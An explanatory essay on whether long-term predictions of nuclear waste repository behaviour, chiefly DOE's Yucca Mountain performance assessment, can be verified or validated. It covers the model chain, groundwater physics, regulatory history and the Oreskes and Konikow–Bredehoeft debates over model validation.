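# Can predictions of long-term nuclear waste repository behavior be validated?

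## What a repository assessment predicts, and how its models are built

Geological disposal means permanently placing long-lived radioactive waste in rock several hundred meters underground. Most of the waste is spent nuclear fuel, the uranium assemblies that operators remove from a reactor once the fuel no longer produces power economically. The rest is mainly high-level waste, the highly radioactive residue of reprocessing such fuel, much of it from making nuclear weapons. Some of the atoms in both stay radioactive for hundreds of thousands of years. No institution can promise to guard a storage pool for that long, and rock that has barely changed in millions of years seems more reliable.

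Before authorities approve construction of a repository, they want an estimate of what will escape from it and how much radiation people nearby will receive. Engineers make this estimate, called a performance assessment, with linked computer models, and it can extend a million years into the future. It supplies much of the evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that the facility is safe enough for its purpose. Since about 1990, philosophers, hydrologists and official reviewers have argued over whether anyone can show that the models are right. Much of the argument concerns Yucca Mountain, a ridge in Nevada about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, where the US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed to bury the country's spent fuel.

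There is little operating experience to draw on. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026), an analysis for the Congressional Research Service, reports that no country yet has a permanent repository for commercial spent fuel. Finland licensed the first one in October 2026, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026), but has not yet opened it. The United States does bury one kind of waste deep underground, defense waste containing plutonium and similar elements, at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in the salt beds of New Mexico. That plant operates under separate rules.

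### Barriers

Repository designers assume that containers will eventually fail, so they put several barriers between the waste and people and count on each to slow the escape of radionuclides, the unstable atoms that give off radiation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation standards. Its Yucca Mountain rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (eCFR, 2001), defines a barrier as anything that "prevents or substantially reduces the rate of movement of water or radionuclides".

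The innermost barrier is the waste form. Reactor fuel is a ceramic that dissolves slowly, and DOE has turned some of its liquid waste into glass. A container surrounds the waste form. At Yucca Mountain, it would be a package with an outer shell of corrosion-resistant nickel alloy, lying in a tunnel under a titanium cover called a drip shield. The only barrier outside the tunnel is the surrounding rock.

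The Yucca Mountain design is unusual because its tunnels would lie above the water table, in volcanic rock whose pores hold air as well as water. Finland's repository is in wet granite, with clay packed around copper canisters. Little water reaches the waste packages at a dry site, which is an advantage, but oxygen also reaches them and makes several radionuclides easier to dissolve.

Delay is useful because radioactive atoms decay in the meantime. The barriers also affect one another. Heat from the fuel dries out the rock near the tunnels for centuries, and then the water returns. That water's chloride, nitrate and acidity affect how fast the metal corrodes, and its chemistry later affects how readily the fuel dissolves. An error in predicting temperature during the first thousand years can therefore cause an error in predicting leakage much later.

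### From a failed container to a well

Technetium-99, a fission product, is a good radionuclide to follow because it has a half-life of about 211,000 years, dissolves easily in water that contains oxygen, and moves through most rock with little delay. Swift (2019), in *Evaluating Compliance with Long-Term Regulatory Standards*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, diagrammed the computer programs that DOE linked together for its complete assessment, called the total system performance assessment (TSPA).

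The chain starts with an infiltration model, which estimates how much rain and snowmelt sinks below the reach of plant roots. The program TOUGH2 then calculates how that water moves down through the mountain. Its main result is the percolation flux, the rate at which water descends through unsaturated rock, usually in millimeters a year. A second TOUGH2 model, on the scale of a single tunnel, calculates what share of the water drips in, since much of it runs around the opening. Another program, NUFT, calculates the temperature and humidity at the waste packages. WAPDEG uses such conditions to estimate how fast the drip shields and packages corrode, and so when a package first has a hole in it.

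If a waste package fails, moisture reaches the fuel, the fuel begins to dissolve, and technetium goes into solution. DOE modeled this stage inside GoldSim, the program that passes results between the others. The technetium then leaves the package, crosses the tunnel floor and enters the rock. From there, the program FEHM tracks it down through a few hundred meters of unsaturated rock to the water table, then south with the groundwater toward the farming community of Amargosa Valley. About 18 kilometers from the repository, a well brings it to the surface. The last model, ERMYN, converts the concentration in the well water into a yearly dose from drinking the water and eating food grown with it.

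Two pieces of physics do most of the work underground. One is mass balance, which is bookkeeping. For any block of rock, over any stretch of time:

*change in the amount inside = amount that flows in − amount that flows out − amount that decays*

(Some radionuclides need a fourth term for the new atoms created when other elements decay.) Decay alone removes about 3% of the technetium in 10,000 years and about 96% in a million years.

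The other is Darcy's law, after the French engineer Henry Darcy, who ran water through columns of sand in the 1850s. He found that the flow through each square meter of sand is proportional to the drop in water level along the column, divided by the column's length:

*flow per unit area = K × (drop in water level ÷ distance)*

K is the hydraulic conductivity, which is large for gravel and tiny for clay. In unsaturated rock, K falls steeply as the rock dries, so modelers need a curve of K values for each rock layer instead of the single value that is enough below the water table.

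In a made-up example, K is 10 meters a year and the water table drops 1 meter per kilometer, so the law gives a flow of 1 centimeter a year. But water moves only through the connected openings in the rock, so its actual speed is the flow divided by the fraction of the rock that those openings occupy. If they make up 10% of the rock, the water moves 10 centimeters a year and takes 180,000 years to travel 18 kilometers. Almost half the technetium decays on the way. If the water flows only through a few fractures that make up 0.1% of the rock, it moves 10 meters a year and arrives in 1,800 years with nearly all the technetium still in it. The two cases use the same law, conductivity and water levels, and differ only in someone's judgment about where in the rock the water goes.

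Dilution in the well water lowers the dose people receive. *Recommendations on Postclosure Aspects of Generic Standards for the Permanent Disposal* (Kessler, Swift and colleagues, 2023), written for the American Nuclear Society, explains that regulators use "dose" as shorthand for dose equivalent, a measure of risk in sieverts that allows for the type of radiation and the part of the body it reaches. People in the United States receive roughly 3 millisieverts (mSv) a year from natural sources. For its groundwater limits, EPA fixed the yearly volume of water at 3,000 acre-feet, about 3.7 billion liters. If one gram of technetium-99 reached the well in a year, that volume would dilute it to about 0.17 becquerels (decays per second) per liter. Someone who drank 2 liters a day would take in about 125 becquerels a year, which at the standard conversion for adults is 0.00008 mSv. Nearly two kilograms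 of technetium would have to arrive every year for drinking water alone to give that person 0.15 mSv, the stricter of the two limits that EPA set for individuals.

### From a conceptual model to a dose estimate

All of this is based on a conceptual model, an account of which processes, structures and boundaries matter, made before anyone writes equations. It might include the claims that water moves mainly through fractures and that a volcano could break through the repository.

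DOE built its conceptual model from a list of features, events and processes, such as corrosion and earthquakes. By Swift's count, it examined 374, kept 152 and left out 222. The EPA rule allowed it to leave out anything with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring, and anything more likely that would not significantly change the results in the first 10,000 years. DOE then sorted the possible futures into four classes: one in which nothing disruptive happens, one in which some packages or drip shields fail early, one with volcanic activity and one with earthquakes.

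The equations come next, mostly mass balance and Darcy's law with additions for heat and chemistry. Nobody can solve them by hand for a real mountain, so a computer code divides the rock into cells, applies the equations to each cell and its neighbors, and advances through time in small steps. Each cell needs parameters, such as permeability or how strongly a mineral binds plutonium.

About 400 of those parameters are uncertain in the TSPA for the license application. DOE gave each a range of values with probabilities attached and drew samples from it, a procedure known as Monte Carlo simulation. It used a variant called Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into intervals of equal probability and draws one value from each, so that even a few hundred runs cover the extremes. Swift distinguishes this uncertainty about fixed but imperfectly known quantities from the randomness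 of future events, such as the date of an earthquake.

The earthquake calculation combines the two. DOE drew 300 sets of parameter values. For each set, it computed the dose for a few earthquake dates and amounts of damage, interpolated between those results to cover many possible seismic histories, and averaged over those histories, weighted by probability. This produced 300 curves of expected dose over time. The regulator compares the mean of such curves, summed over the different kinds of future, with the dose limit.

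So the final number is an average over earthquakes that may never happen and rock properties that nobody knows exactly. A hydrologist who could sample the well in 10,000 years would find a single concentration, produced by the one history that occurred. It could differ a good deal from the average without showing that the average was wrong.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Engineers have three words for checking this kind of work, and in ordinary use they mean fairly modest things by them.

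Verification is checking that a code solves its equations correctly. A programmer gives the code a flow problem simple enough to have an exact answer on paper and compares the two, or confirms that the water entering the grid equals the water leaving it plus the water in storage. Nothing about Nevada comes into it, and a verified code may still contain the wrong equations for the site. (The philosophers who later criticized the field took "verify" to mean proof of truth, which is a good deal more.)

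Calibration is adjusting parameters until a model's output matches observations. No instrument measures the permeability of a whole mountain, so modelers start with values from boreholes and rock samples. They run the model, compare the moisture it predicts with the moisture in the boreholes, and change the values until the two agree. DOE's chain of models calibrates flow in the unsaturated rock this way. The agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the modelers chose the values to produce it.

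Validating a model means showing that it represents the real system well enough for its intended use, normally by predicting something that wasn't used in calibration and then measuring it. A bridge engineer can test a model's predictions by loading the bridge. Repository modelers cannot test the predicted dose at the well this way, but they can test parts of their chain of models. For example, they can heat a block of rock for a few years and check whether its temperature and moisture follow the calculated curves.

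### Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 divided the work among three agencies. DOE would find a site, then build and run the repository. EPA would set the radiation standards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent regulator, would write rules to apply those standards and decide whether to license the repository. In 1987 Congress told DOE to work on Yucca Mountain alone, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Licensing Yucca Mountain*. Nevada has fought the project for decades, and in January 2026 the Nevada Commission on Nuclear Projects (2026) described the 1987 choice as political and the site as scientifically flawed.

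EPA's first standard for the mountain, in 2001, set a dose limit for 10,000 years only. DOE had to calculate later doses too, but no limit applied to them. According to EPA's summary of the rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, a federal appeals court struck down the cutoff in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences had recommended a standard that covers the time of peak risk. EPA added a second limit in 2008. Both limits protect a hypothetical resident who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, has the same diet as people in Amargosa Valley today, and drinks 2 liters of well water a day. The last column gives the highest mean annual doses that DOE calculated for its license application, taken from Swift's talk.

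| Time after disposal | Limit on yearly dose | DOE's highest mean dose |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 years | 0.15 mSv | 0.0024 mSv |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | 1 mSv | 0.02 mSv |

DOE's results are about one-sixtieth of the first limit and one-fiftieth of the second. Margins that large would settle whether the repository meets them if everyone trusted the models. EPA requires DOE to show a "reasonable expectation" of meeting the limits rather than certainty because, according to the rule on eCFR, "absolute proof is impossible to attain for disposal".

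Some specialists would end numerical dose limits earlier. Kessler's committee, with Swift as lead author, recommended that the rules for future repositories set dose limits for only the first 10,000 years. From then up to a million years, the applicant would have to show that nothing is likely to make the repository behave very differently.

DOE applied for permission to build the repository in June 2008. The application ran to 8,646 pages, of which 3,456 dealt with safety after closure, and NRC staff responded with about 673 formal requests for more information. The Obama administration then decided to abandon the project, and in March 2010 DOE asked to withdraw the application. An NRC licensing board refused, but Congress was cutting funding for the review, and the board suspended the hearing on September 30, 2011. NRC staff finished their technical review after a 2013 court order and concluded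 in January 2015 that the application met the requirements, except that DOE did not hold certain land and water rights.

Despite that conclusion, the NRC cannot make a licensing decision until the hearing is finished, according to NRC's *High-Level Waste Disposal*. The boards had admitted about 300 objections from Nevada and other parties before the proceeding stopped. Nevada later asked the NRC to restart it so that the state could move to have the application thrown out, but the NRC declined.

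At the end of 2026, Yucca Mountain is still the only site that DOE may consider by law, and DOE's license application is still pending. DOE has done nothing to resume licensing and Congress has not funded it, according to a House committee memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). Over 99,000 tons of commercial spent fuel are now in storage, according to the same memo. In February, NRC (2026) dropped a proposed rule on repository security that had been pending since 2007. In July, Northey and Camacho (2026) reported in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* that a White House plan would end Yucca Mountain's status as the sole repository site and send waste to states willing to take it. DOE has signed preliminary agreements with six states to explore hosting "innovation campuses", whose work could include disposal. Nevada's senators have a bill to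 rule out Yucca Mountain permanently, Portuondo (2026) reported in August in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*.

Wherever the repository is built, the regulator has to rule on construction before any waste is underground, and on a predicted dose that nobody will receive for thousands of years, if ever. Monitoring would continue after the waste went in, and operators could still remove it for some decades. But a package that has not leaked after fifty years fits DOE's corrosion model and a model in which packages start to fail after five hundred years equally well.

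## The argument that models of open natural systems cannot be verified or validated

In February 1994, *Science* published *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, a six-page article by Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz. It opens with the claim, "Verification and validation of numerical models of natural systems is impossible." Oreskes and Belitz were earth scientists at Dartmouth College, and Shrader-Frechette was a philosopher at the University of South Florida. They wrote about earth science in general, but in their experience claims of verified and validated models were especially common where policy was at stake, as at Yucca Mountain. The groundwater scientists Konikow and Bredehoeft had objected to the same terms two years earlier. By August 2019, other publications had cited the *Science* article more than 1,800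 times, according to the philosopher of science Parker in *Model Evaluation* (2020).

The argument has several steps, and some are much stronger than others.

### Truth and closed systems

"Verify" comes from the Latin for "true", so Oreskes and colleagues take a verified model to be one that has been shown to be true. They argue that a proposition can be shown to be true only in a closed system, meaning one whose description already includes everything that could affect the result. Arithmetic is closed because 2 + 2 = 4 depends only on the definitions of the symbols. Their example of an open system is a writer who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains, but is out when it rains because the writer's mother has died. The promise looks false to anyone who doesn't know about the death. It was sincere but incomplete, because it left out everything that might prevent the writer from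 keeping it.

The paper presents this as a consequence of the laws of symbolic logic, which puts it too strongly. Logic lets anyone infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q" in any system. The problem is that "if p then q" holds only when other things are equal, and a note in the paper acknowledges that this is what is meant. Put that way, the claim is hard to deny. DOE's prediction that doses will stay under the limit depends on its equations and parameters, and also on the assumption that nothing it left out matters. DOE left out more than half of the features, events and processes on its list.

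The paper accepts that programmers may be able to verify the closed parts of a computer code. It objects when engineers call a whole code verified because it reproduces an analytical solution. People write such codes for problems that have no analytical solution, so the comparison covers only the cases where the code is least needed. The paper proposes calling this exercise benchmarking, after the surveyor's benchmark, an accepted reference point whose absolute value nobody can know.

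They are slightly less critical of the term "validation", which suggests legitimacy rather than truth. A contract is valid if nothing has nullified it, and a code with no detectable flaws might be valid in that sense. But DOE had defined validation as determining that a "code or model indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". They reply that a code is only a template until someone enters the numbers for a site, and that nobody can demonstrate that the resulting model matches the site. Nordstrom (2012), in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, later wrote that heavy use of computer codes had blurred the line between code and model.

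### Why a model of rock stays open

A groundwater model needs a conductivity and a porosity for every cell, but hydrologists have measurements for only a few places. They also usually test a volume of rock much smaller than a model cell, which may be tens of meters or even kilometers across, and a cell's conductivity is not simply the average of the conductivities within it. For example, if a block consists of two equally thick layers, one with a conductivity of 1 meter a year and the other with 100, its effective conductivity is about 50 meters a year for water flowing along the layers and about 2 for water flowing across them. Even perfect measurements of both layers therefore leave a 25-fold uncertainty if the direction of flow relative to the layers is unknown.

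More drilling would help only up to a point, because closely spaced holes change how water moves through the rock. Oreskes and colleagues remark that knowing everything about the region would require mining it out.

The data contain assumptions too. Geochemists often assume that minerals have reached chemical equilibrium with the surrounding water because they lack data on reaction rates, although many rocks contain evidence of disequilibrium. Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, discuss a 2001 argument by Norton and Suppe that every instrument reading is already a model, so raw data have no special standing over processed data. If that is right, depending on assumptions is not a flaw particular to simulations. Bokulich and Oreskes reply that all data can depend on models without being equally trustworthy, and that simulations are sometimes more trustworthy than measurements.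 They cite a dispute in which satellite and weather-balloon data seemed to contradict climate models, and the models turned out to be more reliable.

In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science* (2003), Oreskes later distinguished three ways a model can be open: in its concept, its equations and its parameters. She added that an open model can be good by current standards and still omit something that nobody has recognized. For example, according to Bokulich and Oreskes, atmospheric chemists understood reactions between gases fairly well but left reactions involving other phases out of early ozone layer models because they thought them unimportant. The models badly underpredicted the loss of ozone. Oreskes and Belitz had pointed out in 2001 that leaving out a poorly understood process amounts to giving it a value of zero.

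Each missing process added to a model brings its own parameters and its own connections to the rest of the model. As the model becomes more realistic, it therefore becomes harder to tell whether a test of it means anything, which Oreskes describes as a complexity paradox. DOE's total system performance assessment is about as exposed to this problem as a model can be.

### When a prediction fails

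Nobody can test a model by itself, because its predictions also depend on auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions about inputs, instruments and surroundings that connect the model to an observation. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the model or in any of these assumptions. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine.

Oreskes illustrates this with Copernicus's theory. If the earth circles the sun, the stars should appear to shift between winter and summer. Astronomers looked for the shift and found none, so many of them rejected the theory. They had relied on a mistaken auxiliary hypothesis, that the stars were near enough for the instruments of the time to detect the shift. Modelers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, recalls a team that spent two months re-analyzing its model before discovering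 that someone had misinterpreted the data.

Oreskes and colleagues nevertheless hold that a mismatch proves a model faulty "in some way". They accept the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists can in principle prove a theory false but never true. This is hard to reconcile with their own point about data, because a mismatch can come entirely from faulty measurement. They observe that modelers usually keep working on a model until it fits. Oreskes and colleagues consider a good fit a worse dilemma than a mismatch.

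### Two aquifers with the same water levels

More than one model can produce the same output. Scientists call this nonuniqueness and philosophers call it underdetermination. It can matter a lot even when the system being modeled is a very simple aquifer.

Picture a strip of aquifer of length L, 10 kilometers. No water crosses the divide at one end (x = 0), and a river fixes the water level at the other (x = L). Rain reaches the water table everywhere at the same rate, the recharge R. The transmissivity T is the rock's conductivity multiplied by the aquifer's thickness. By mass balance, all the recharge between the divide and point x has to flow past x, which makes R × x for each meter of width. By Darcy's law the same flow equals T times the slope of the water table. Setting the two equal and adding up the slope from x to the river gives the water level, or head:

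*h(x) = h(L) + R(L² − x²) / (2T)*

R and T enter only as a ratio, so multiplying both by ten changes nothing that an observation well could detect.

Speed is another matter. Water at x moves at R × x divided by the porosity times the thickness, here 10 meters (100 meters of rock, say, with a tenth of its volume open to flow). Adding up the time over each short stretch gives:

*travel time from x to the river = (10 m ÷ R) × ln(L ÷ x)*

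| | Slow aquifer | Fast aquifer |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge, R | 0.001 m/yr | 0.01 m/yr |
| Transmissivity, T | 1,000 m²/yr | 10,000 m²/yr |
| Water level above the river, at the divide | 50 m | 50 m |
| Water level above the river, at x = 5 km | 37.5 m | 37.5 m |
| Outflow to the river, per meter of width | 10 m³/yr | 100 m³/yr |
| Travel time from x = 1 km to the river | about 23,000 years | about 2,300 years |

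A contaminant that moves with the water reaches the river within the first 10,000 years in one model but not in the other, which matters if a regulator cares about that period. A hundred more observation wells would not help to choose between the models.

Two errors in a model of the same aquifer can cancel each other in the calculated water levels. Suppose the true recharge is 0.01 meters a year and a modeler believes it is 0.001. Calibration will then produce a transmissivity ten times too small, and the calculated water levels will match those in the wells perfectly. The quantity the regulator needs will still be wrong. Oreskes and colleagues stress that there is often no way to know that errors have canceled.

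They also say that evidence cannot decide between two models with the same results, so scientists must choose on grounds such as simplicity, elegance or political preference. That is true only if the models agree on every possible observation, and these two do not. A hydrologist could tell them apart by measuring the outflow to the river or estimating transmissivity with a pumping test. Dating the groundwater would be better still, because in this aquifer the water's age and its travel time both depend on 10 meters divided by R. The hydrologist could then predict the travel time quite well without knowing T.

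So nonuniqueness is often a reason to measure something else, but more measurements don't always resolve it. Geophysicists infer the structure of the earth's interior from earthquake waves recorded at the surface, and infinitely many structures fit any finite set of recordings. Bokulich and Oreskes report that the philosopher Gordon Belot takes such cases as evidence that underdetermination actually happens in science, probably often. For a repository, the most direct way to distinguish between rival models would be to measure the dose itself, thousands of years from now.

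### From a good fit to a prediction

Concluding that a model is true because it matches the data commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which has the form "if p then q; q; therefore p". In the paper's example, a writer plans to stay home and revise if it rains. A friend finds the writer at home revising and concludes that it must be raining, but the writer may have decided to work despite good weather.

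Some hydrologists split their data, calibrated the model on one part, compared its results with the rest, and called the comparison verification. Oreskes and colleagues reply that the comparison is usually unfavorable and that modelers then adjust the parameters again, which makes the second step more calibration. They borrow a term from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who argued that science aims at "empirical adequacy", or agreement with what people can observe, rather than truth. A calibrated model agrees with observations only because someone adjusted it to do so, so they call its empirical adequacy "forced". They argue that saying a model has forced empirical adequacy is very different from saying it is verified.

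Calibration can also change what a parameter means. Bokulich and Oreskes describe river models in which modelers raise the roughness of the riverbed at tributary junctions far above what the size of the gravel would suggest. The roughness value then represents turbulence as well as gravel. It may work well at that junction, but modelers should not expect it to work in another model.

A model that fits all past data may still fail later. One reason is that errors too small to notice in a short record can grow. If a laboratory underestimates a corrosion rate by 0.001 millimeters a year, the error is 0.01 millimeters after a ten-year test but 20 millimeters after 20,000 years. Another reason is that conditions change. Oreskes and colleagues cite post-audits, in which hydrologists compared old groundwater predictions with later events and found the predictions poor. They add that geological changes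 at a repository site are almost certain given enough time.

In their view, a match between predictions and observations confirms a model, meaning that it counts in the model's favor. The more numerous and varied the successful tests, the more probable it is that the underlying concept is sound. They count laboratory experiments, field tests and natural analogues as confirmation, though always partial. They would like scientists to describe a model's fit as good, fair or poor, because such words lead people to ask "good enough for what?"

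They conclude that models are mainly heuristic, meaning useful for guiding further study. Scientists can use them to find inconsistencies in other models or to ask "what if" questions and learn which measurements matter most. The hypothetical aquifer above, for example, shows that measuring recharge would be more useful than drilling more observation wells. A licensing authority, however, has to approve or refuse a repository, and guidance for further study is not enough to make that decision. Oreskes later wrote that DOE's forecasts for 10,000 years ahead had very little scientific value because nobody could compare them with results, but that they could still be useful if they led to a better design or stopped the project.

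### Does the argument prove too much?

The paper accepts that its reasoning implies "we can never verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind", and adds that the same probably holds for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. But if no claim about the world can be verified, being unverified is no reason to trust a repository model less than an engineer's model of a bridge, and a regulator who refused to rely on unverified models could not license the repository or the bridge.

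The authors answer in part that officials hear "validated" as "true" when public safety is at stake. In their view, the word also encourages modelers to expect success, and they had never seen a paper reporting that data had invalidated its model. Rykiel saw no gain in replacing the word, because dictionaries treat "confirm", "validate" and "verify" as near-synonyms. He thought scientists would do better to explain their technical terms to the public.

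Oreskes describes a flood forecast that gives some support to each side. In spring 1997 the US National Weather Service issued two outlooks for the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, of 47.5 and 49 feet, with disclaimers about their uncertainty. The town prepared for 51 feet. The river rose to 54 feet and did at least a billion dollars of damage. Officials had treated model output as fact, as Oreskes and her coauthors feared in 1994, but they did so despite the disclaimers, so more careful vocabulary would probably not have saved the town.

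Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, conceded that changing the terminology would not remove the uncertainties, but said that this was her point, since "calling a model validated does not make it valid". The National Research Council, which advises the US government, adopted her preferred term, "evaluation", in *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007). EPA (1994) had kept "validation", defining it through peer review and, usually, statistical measures. A 2025 review of epidemic models, *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, still lists calibration on actual data among the methods of validation, a usage that Oreskes et al. (1994) rejected.

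Oreskes gives a better answer to the charge of proving too much in a 2003 essay that compares the track records of different sciences. The National Weather Service makes about 10 million forecasts a year, and forecasters have corrected their models after countless failures. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the minute because the system repeats itself and has few quantities to measure. Geologists who forecast the behavior of a complex site over thousands of years have neither advantage. This argument is much stronger than the one from closed systems because it gives a reason to trust the bridge model more than the repository model without requiring anyone to be certain. Engineers have seen many bridges carry their loads and many others fail.

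Oreskes warns against trusting a model too much because its past predictions were accurate. Ptolemy's earth-centered astronomy gave better predictions than Copernicus's until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits, which she takes to show that false models can predict well. The same example could also show that a false model can be accurate enough for a practical use such as navigation.

### Valid for a purpose

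Rykiel defends validation on those grounds. He considers a model validated if it is "acceptable for its intended use because it meets specified performance requirements". Anyone who claims that a model is valid has to state its purpose, the criteria it must meet and the context in which it applies. For example, a model of the vegetation on Mount Saint Helens might be valid as long as the volcano does not erupt. As a starting convention for ecology, he proposes that a model's most important outputs should fall within the 95% confidence interval of the observations 75% of the time. He agrees with the 1994 paper that passing such a test cannot prove that the mechanisms in the model are right.

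Under his definition, many models can still be called validated, but the definition helps little with a repository's dose calculation. His performance test compares a model's output with observations of the real system, and there are no observations of the dose. He also holds that a model needs a new validation when its context changes, and over a million years the context is sure to change. By his standard, DOE could validate parts of its chain of models, such as a model of how heat spreads through rock during a test lasting a few years, but not the final dose estimate.

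The hydrologist Chin-Fu Tsang made a similar proposal, to validate a model for a particular process, site or range of conditions. If the data were too uncertain for the model to meet a criterion, he would replace the criterion with one that was more plausible and still acceptable. Oreskes and colleagues ask, "Who decides what is plausible and what is acceptable?" They make the same point against Davis and co-workers at Sandia National Laboratories, who wanted a model to be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, and object that the regulations themselves might be inadequate. That is a fair complaint about the regulations, but a model can be adequate for testing compliance even with a bad regulation.

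Bokulich and Oreskes object on more practical grounds that many "validated" models have failed at the task for which modelers validated them. In the hydrological cases that Oreskes and Belitz studied in 2001, the usual cause was an unexpected change in outside influences, such as human pumping of groundwater. Bokulich and Oreskes add that geoscience data are often so scarce that modelers need all of them to build the model and have none left to test it.

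Parker gives the most careful version of the idea, arguing that even "confirmation" is the wrong word for a whole model. Modelers already know that their models contain idealizations and are, strictly speaking, false, so there is no point in asking whether the evidence supports their truth. Worse, someone who believes that a model "has been confirmed" may trust outputs that nobody has checked. She thinks evaluators should instead test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a stated purpose, meaning that certain users, with a certain method and in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose with it.

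The two aquifers fit this scheme well. Both models are adequate for predicting water levels. Both also give the same answer on whether water needs more than 1,000 years to reach the river, so nobody has to choose between them for that purpose. Their answers differ only if the question is about 10,000 years. DOE's large margins have a similar appeal, because a calculated dose of one-sixtieth of the limit could be wrong by a factor of ten and still give the right verdict.

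That reassurance depends on having considered all the serious alternatives. Suppose the only known limit on recharge is the rainfall, 0.2 meters a year. A recharge of 0.2 with a transmissivity of 200,000 gives the same water levels and a travel time of 115 years. Ruling out that case requires evidence from outside the model.

Parker distinguishes direct tests, which try a model on a sample of its intended uses, from indirect tests, which try it on something similar. In her example, scientists do not want to wait for a reactor accident to learn whether their model of drifting radioactive material is adequate, so they test it on other materials in other places. If the test sites are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success gives only weak support. Every test of a repository model is indirect, and the difference between ten years and ten thousand is much harder to judge than the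 difference between flat and hilly terrain. Parker accepts that evaluators may be unable to tell whether a model is adequate for a given purpose. They can then look for an easier purpose that is still of interest, such as finding out which outcomes are possible.

### How much confirmation is enough?

People act on evidence that falls short of proof all the time, and the 1994 authors do not deny it. Affirming the consequent is a fallacy only for someone who claims certainty. For someone who deals in probabilities, a successful prediction is a perfectly good reason to believe a model more, provided that its rivals predicted something else. Bayes' rule puts this as a formula for two competing models, A and B:

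*odds on A after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is right ÷ probability if B is right)*

The water levels are equally probable under the slow-aquifer and fast-aquifer models, so the fraction is 1. If the odds were even at the start, they are still even after measurements from a hundred wells. If a laboratory then dates the water and gets ages that are twenty times more probable under the slow-aquifer model, the odds become 20 to 1 in favor of that model. That is a probability of about 95%, which would be enough for many decisions.

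This is why the variety of tests matters. Davis and co-workers had argued that testing a model under conditions irrelevant to compliance wastes money and can lead to the needless rejection of a model that is adequate for its task. Oreskes and colleagues concede that this may sometimes happen, but hold that success in very different settings is important support for the concept behind the model, while failure helps to identify its limits. Bayes' rule supports their view as long as the rival models make different predictions about the new setting, because a test on which they all agree does very little to show which is right.

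The formula cannot assign a probability to a model that nobody has thought of. It divides the 95% among the models on the list, so a chemist who calculated such odds for the ozone layer in 1980 would have divided them among models that all lacked the decisive reactions. Openness is therefore a real difficulty for probabilities, even though it seemed too strict a standard for proof. Hydrologists can use evidence to rank the models they have built for a site, but they have to use judgment to decide how much probability to reserve for the models they have not built.

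## The dispute among groundwater scientists over the word validation

Two years before the *Science* article, Konikow and Bredehoeft, hydrologists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) who built groundwater models themselves, asked their colleagues to stop using the word "validation". In *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992), they treated each model as a scientific hypothesis, which tests can refute but never prove. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) explained in *Ground-water models*, an editorial for fellow hydrologists, that they took this view from Popper.

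Konikow and Bredehoeft considered models valuable and thought that studying prediction errors improved the models. They objected to modelers calibrating a model to a record of water levels and then calling it validated. They called such calibration "history matching" and thought it showed little about how well the model would predict.

They took validation to mean a process that guarantees a correct representation of the physical world, a standard no model could meet. NRC had already set a similar standard in 1984, when it defined validation as ensuring that a model correctly represents the intended process or system.

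### Three case histories

Konikow and Bredehoeft used three case histories to argue that calibration does not lead to a unique model. One was the Dakota Aquifer, a sandstone layer under South Dakota where wells once flowed without pumping. *Regional Flow in the Dakota Aquifer* (Bredehoeft, Neuzil and Milly, 1983) describes decades of argument over where the water came from. N. H. Darton, who studied the aquifer in the 1890s, thought most of it entered the sandstone in the Black Hills and traveled hundreds of miles east. Later geologists suggested that the weight of overlying sediment was squeezing water out of the sandstone, or that limestone underneath was supplying it.

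Bredehoeft and his coauthors simulated the sandstone together with the shale around it. They concluded that before anyone drilled wells, most of the water entered and left the sandstone through the shale, and that most of the water released from storage since then came from the shale too. The Groundwater Project's *Storage Depletion in a Thick Confining Layer* attributes only about 2% of the water discharged up to 1980 to storage in the sandstone.

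The simulation required shale 10 to 1,000 times more conductive than Bredehoeft and colleagues had measured in boreholes and in the laboratory. They inferred that water leaked mainly through fractures that their measurements had missed. They then simulated how sulfate would spread through the aquifer and got a reasonable match to the pattern in the wells, which provides some independent support. But if the model had left out some other source of water, calibration could also have inflated the conductivity.

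In New Mexico, scientists disagreed about whether the usual physics applied at all. Around 1987, observers saw brine seeping into the tunnels of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. Bredehoeft suggested that the salt was slightly permeable and perhaps saturated, so brine would keep flowing in from farther away according to Darcy's law. Others thought that undisturbed salt held its brine in isolated pores, and that digging the tunnels had cracked the salt and connected the pores nearby. They expected the seepage to die away once the damaged zone had drained. The difference matters because brine can carry radionuclides away and corrodes steel waste drums, producing gas.

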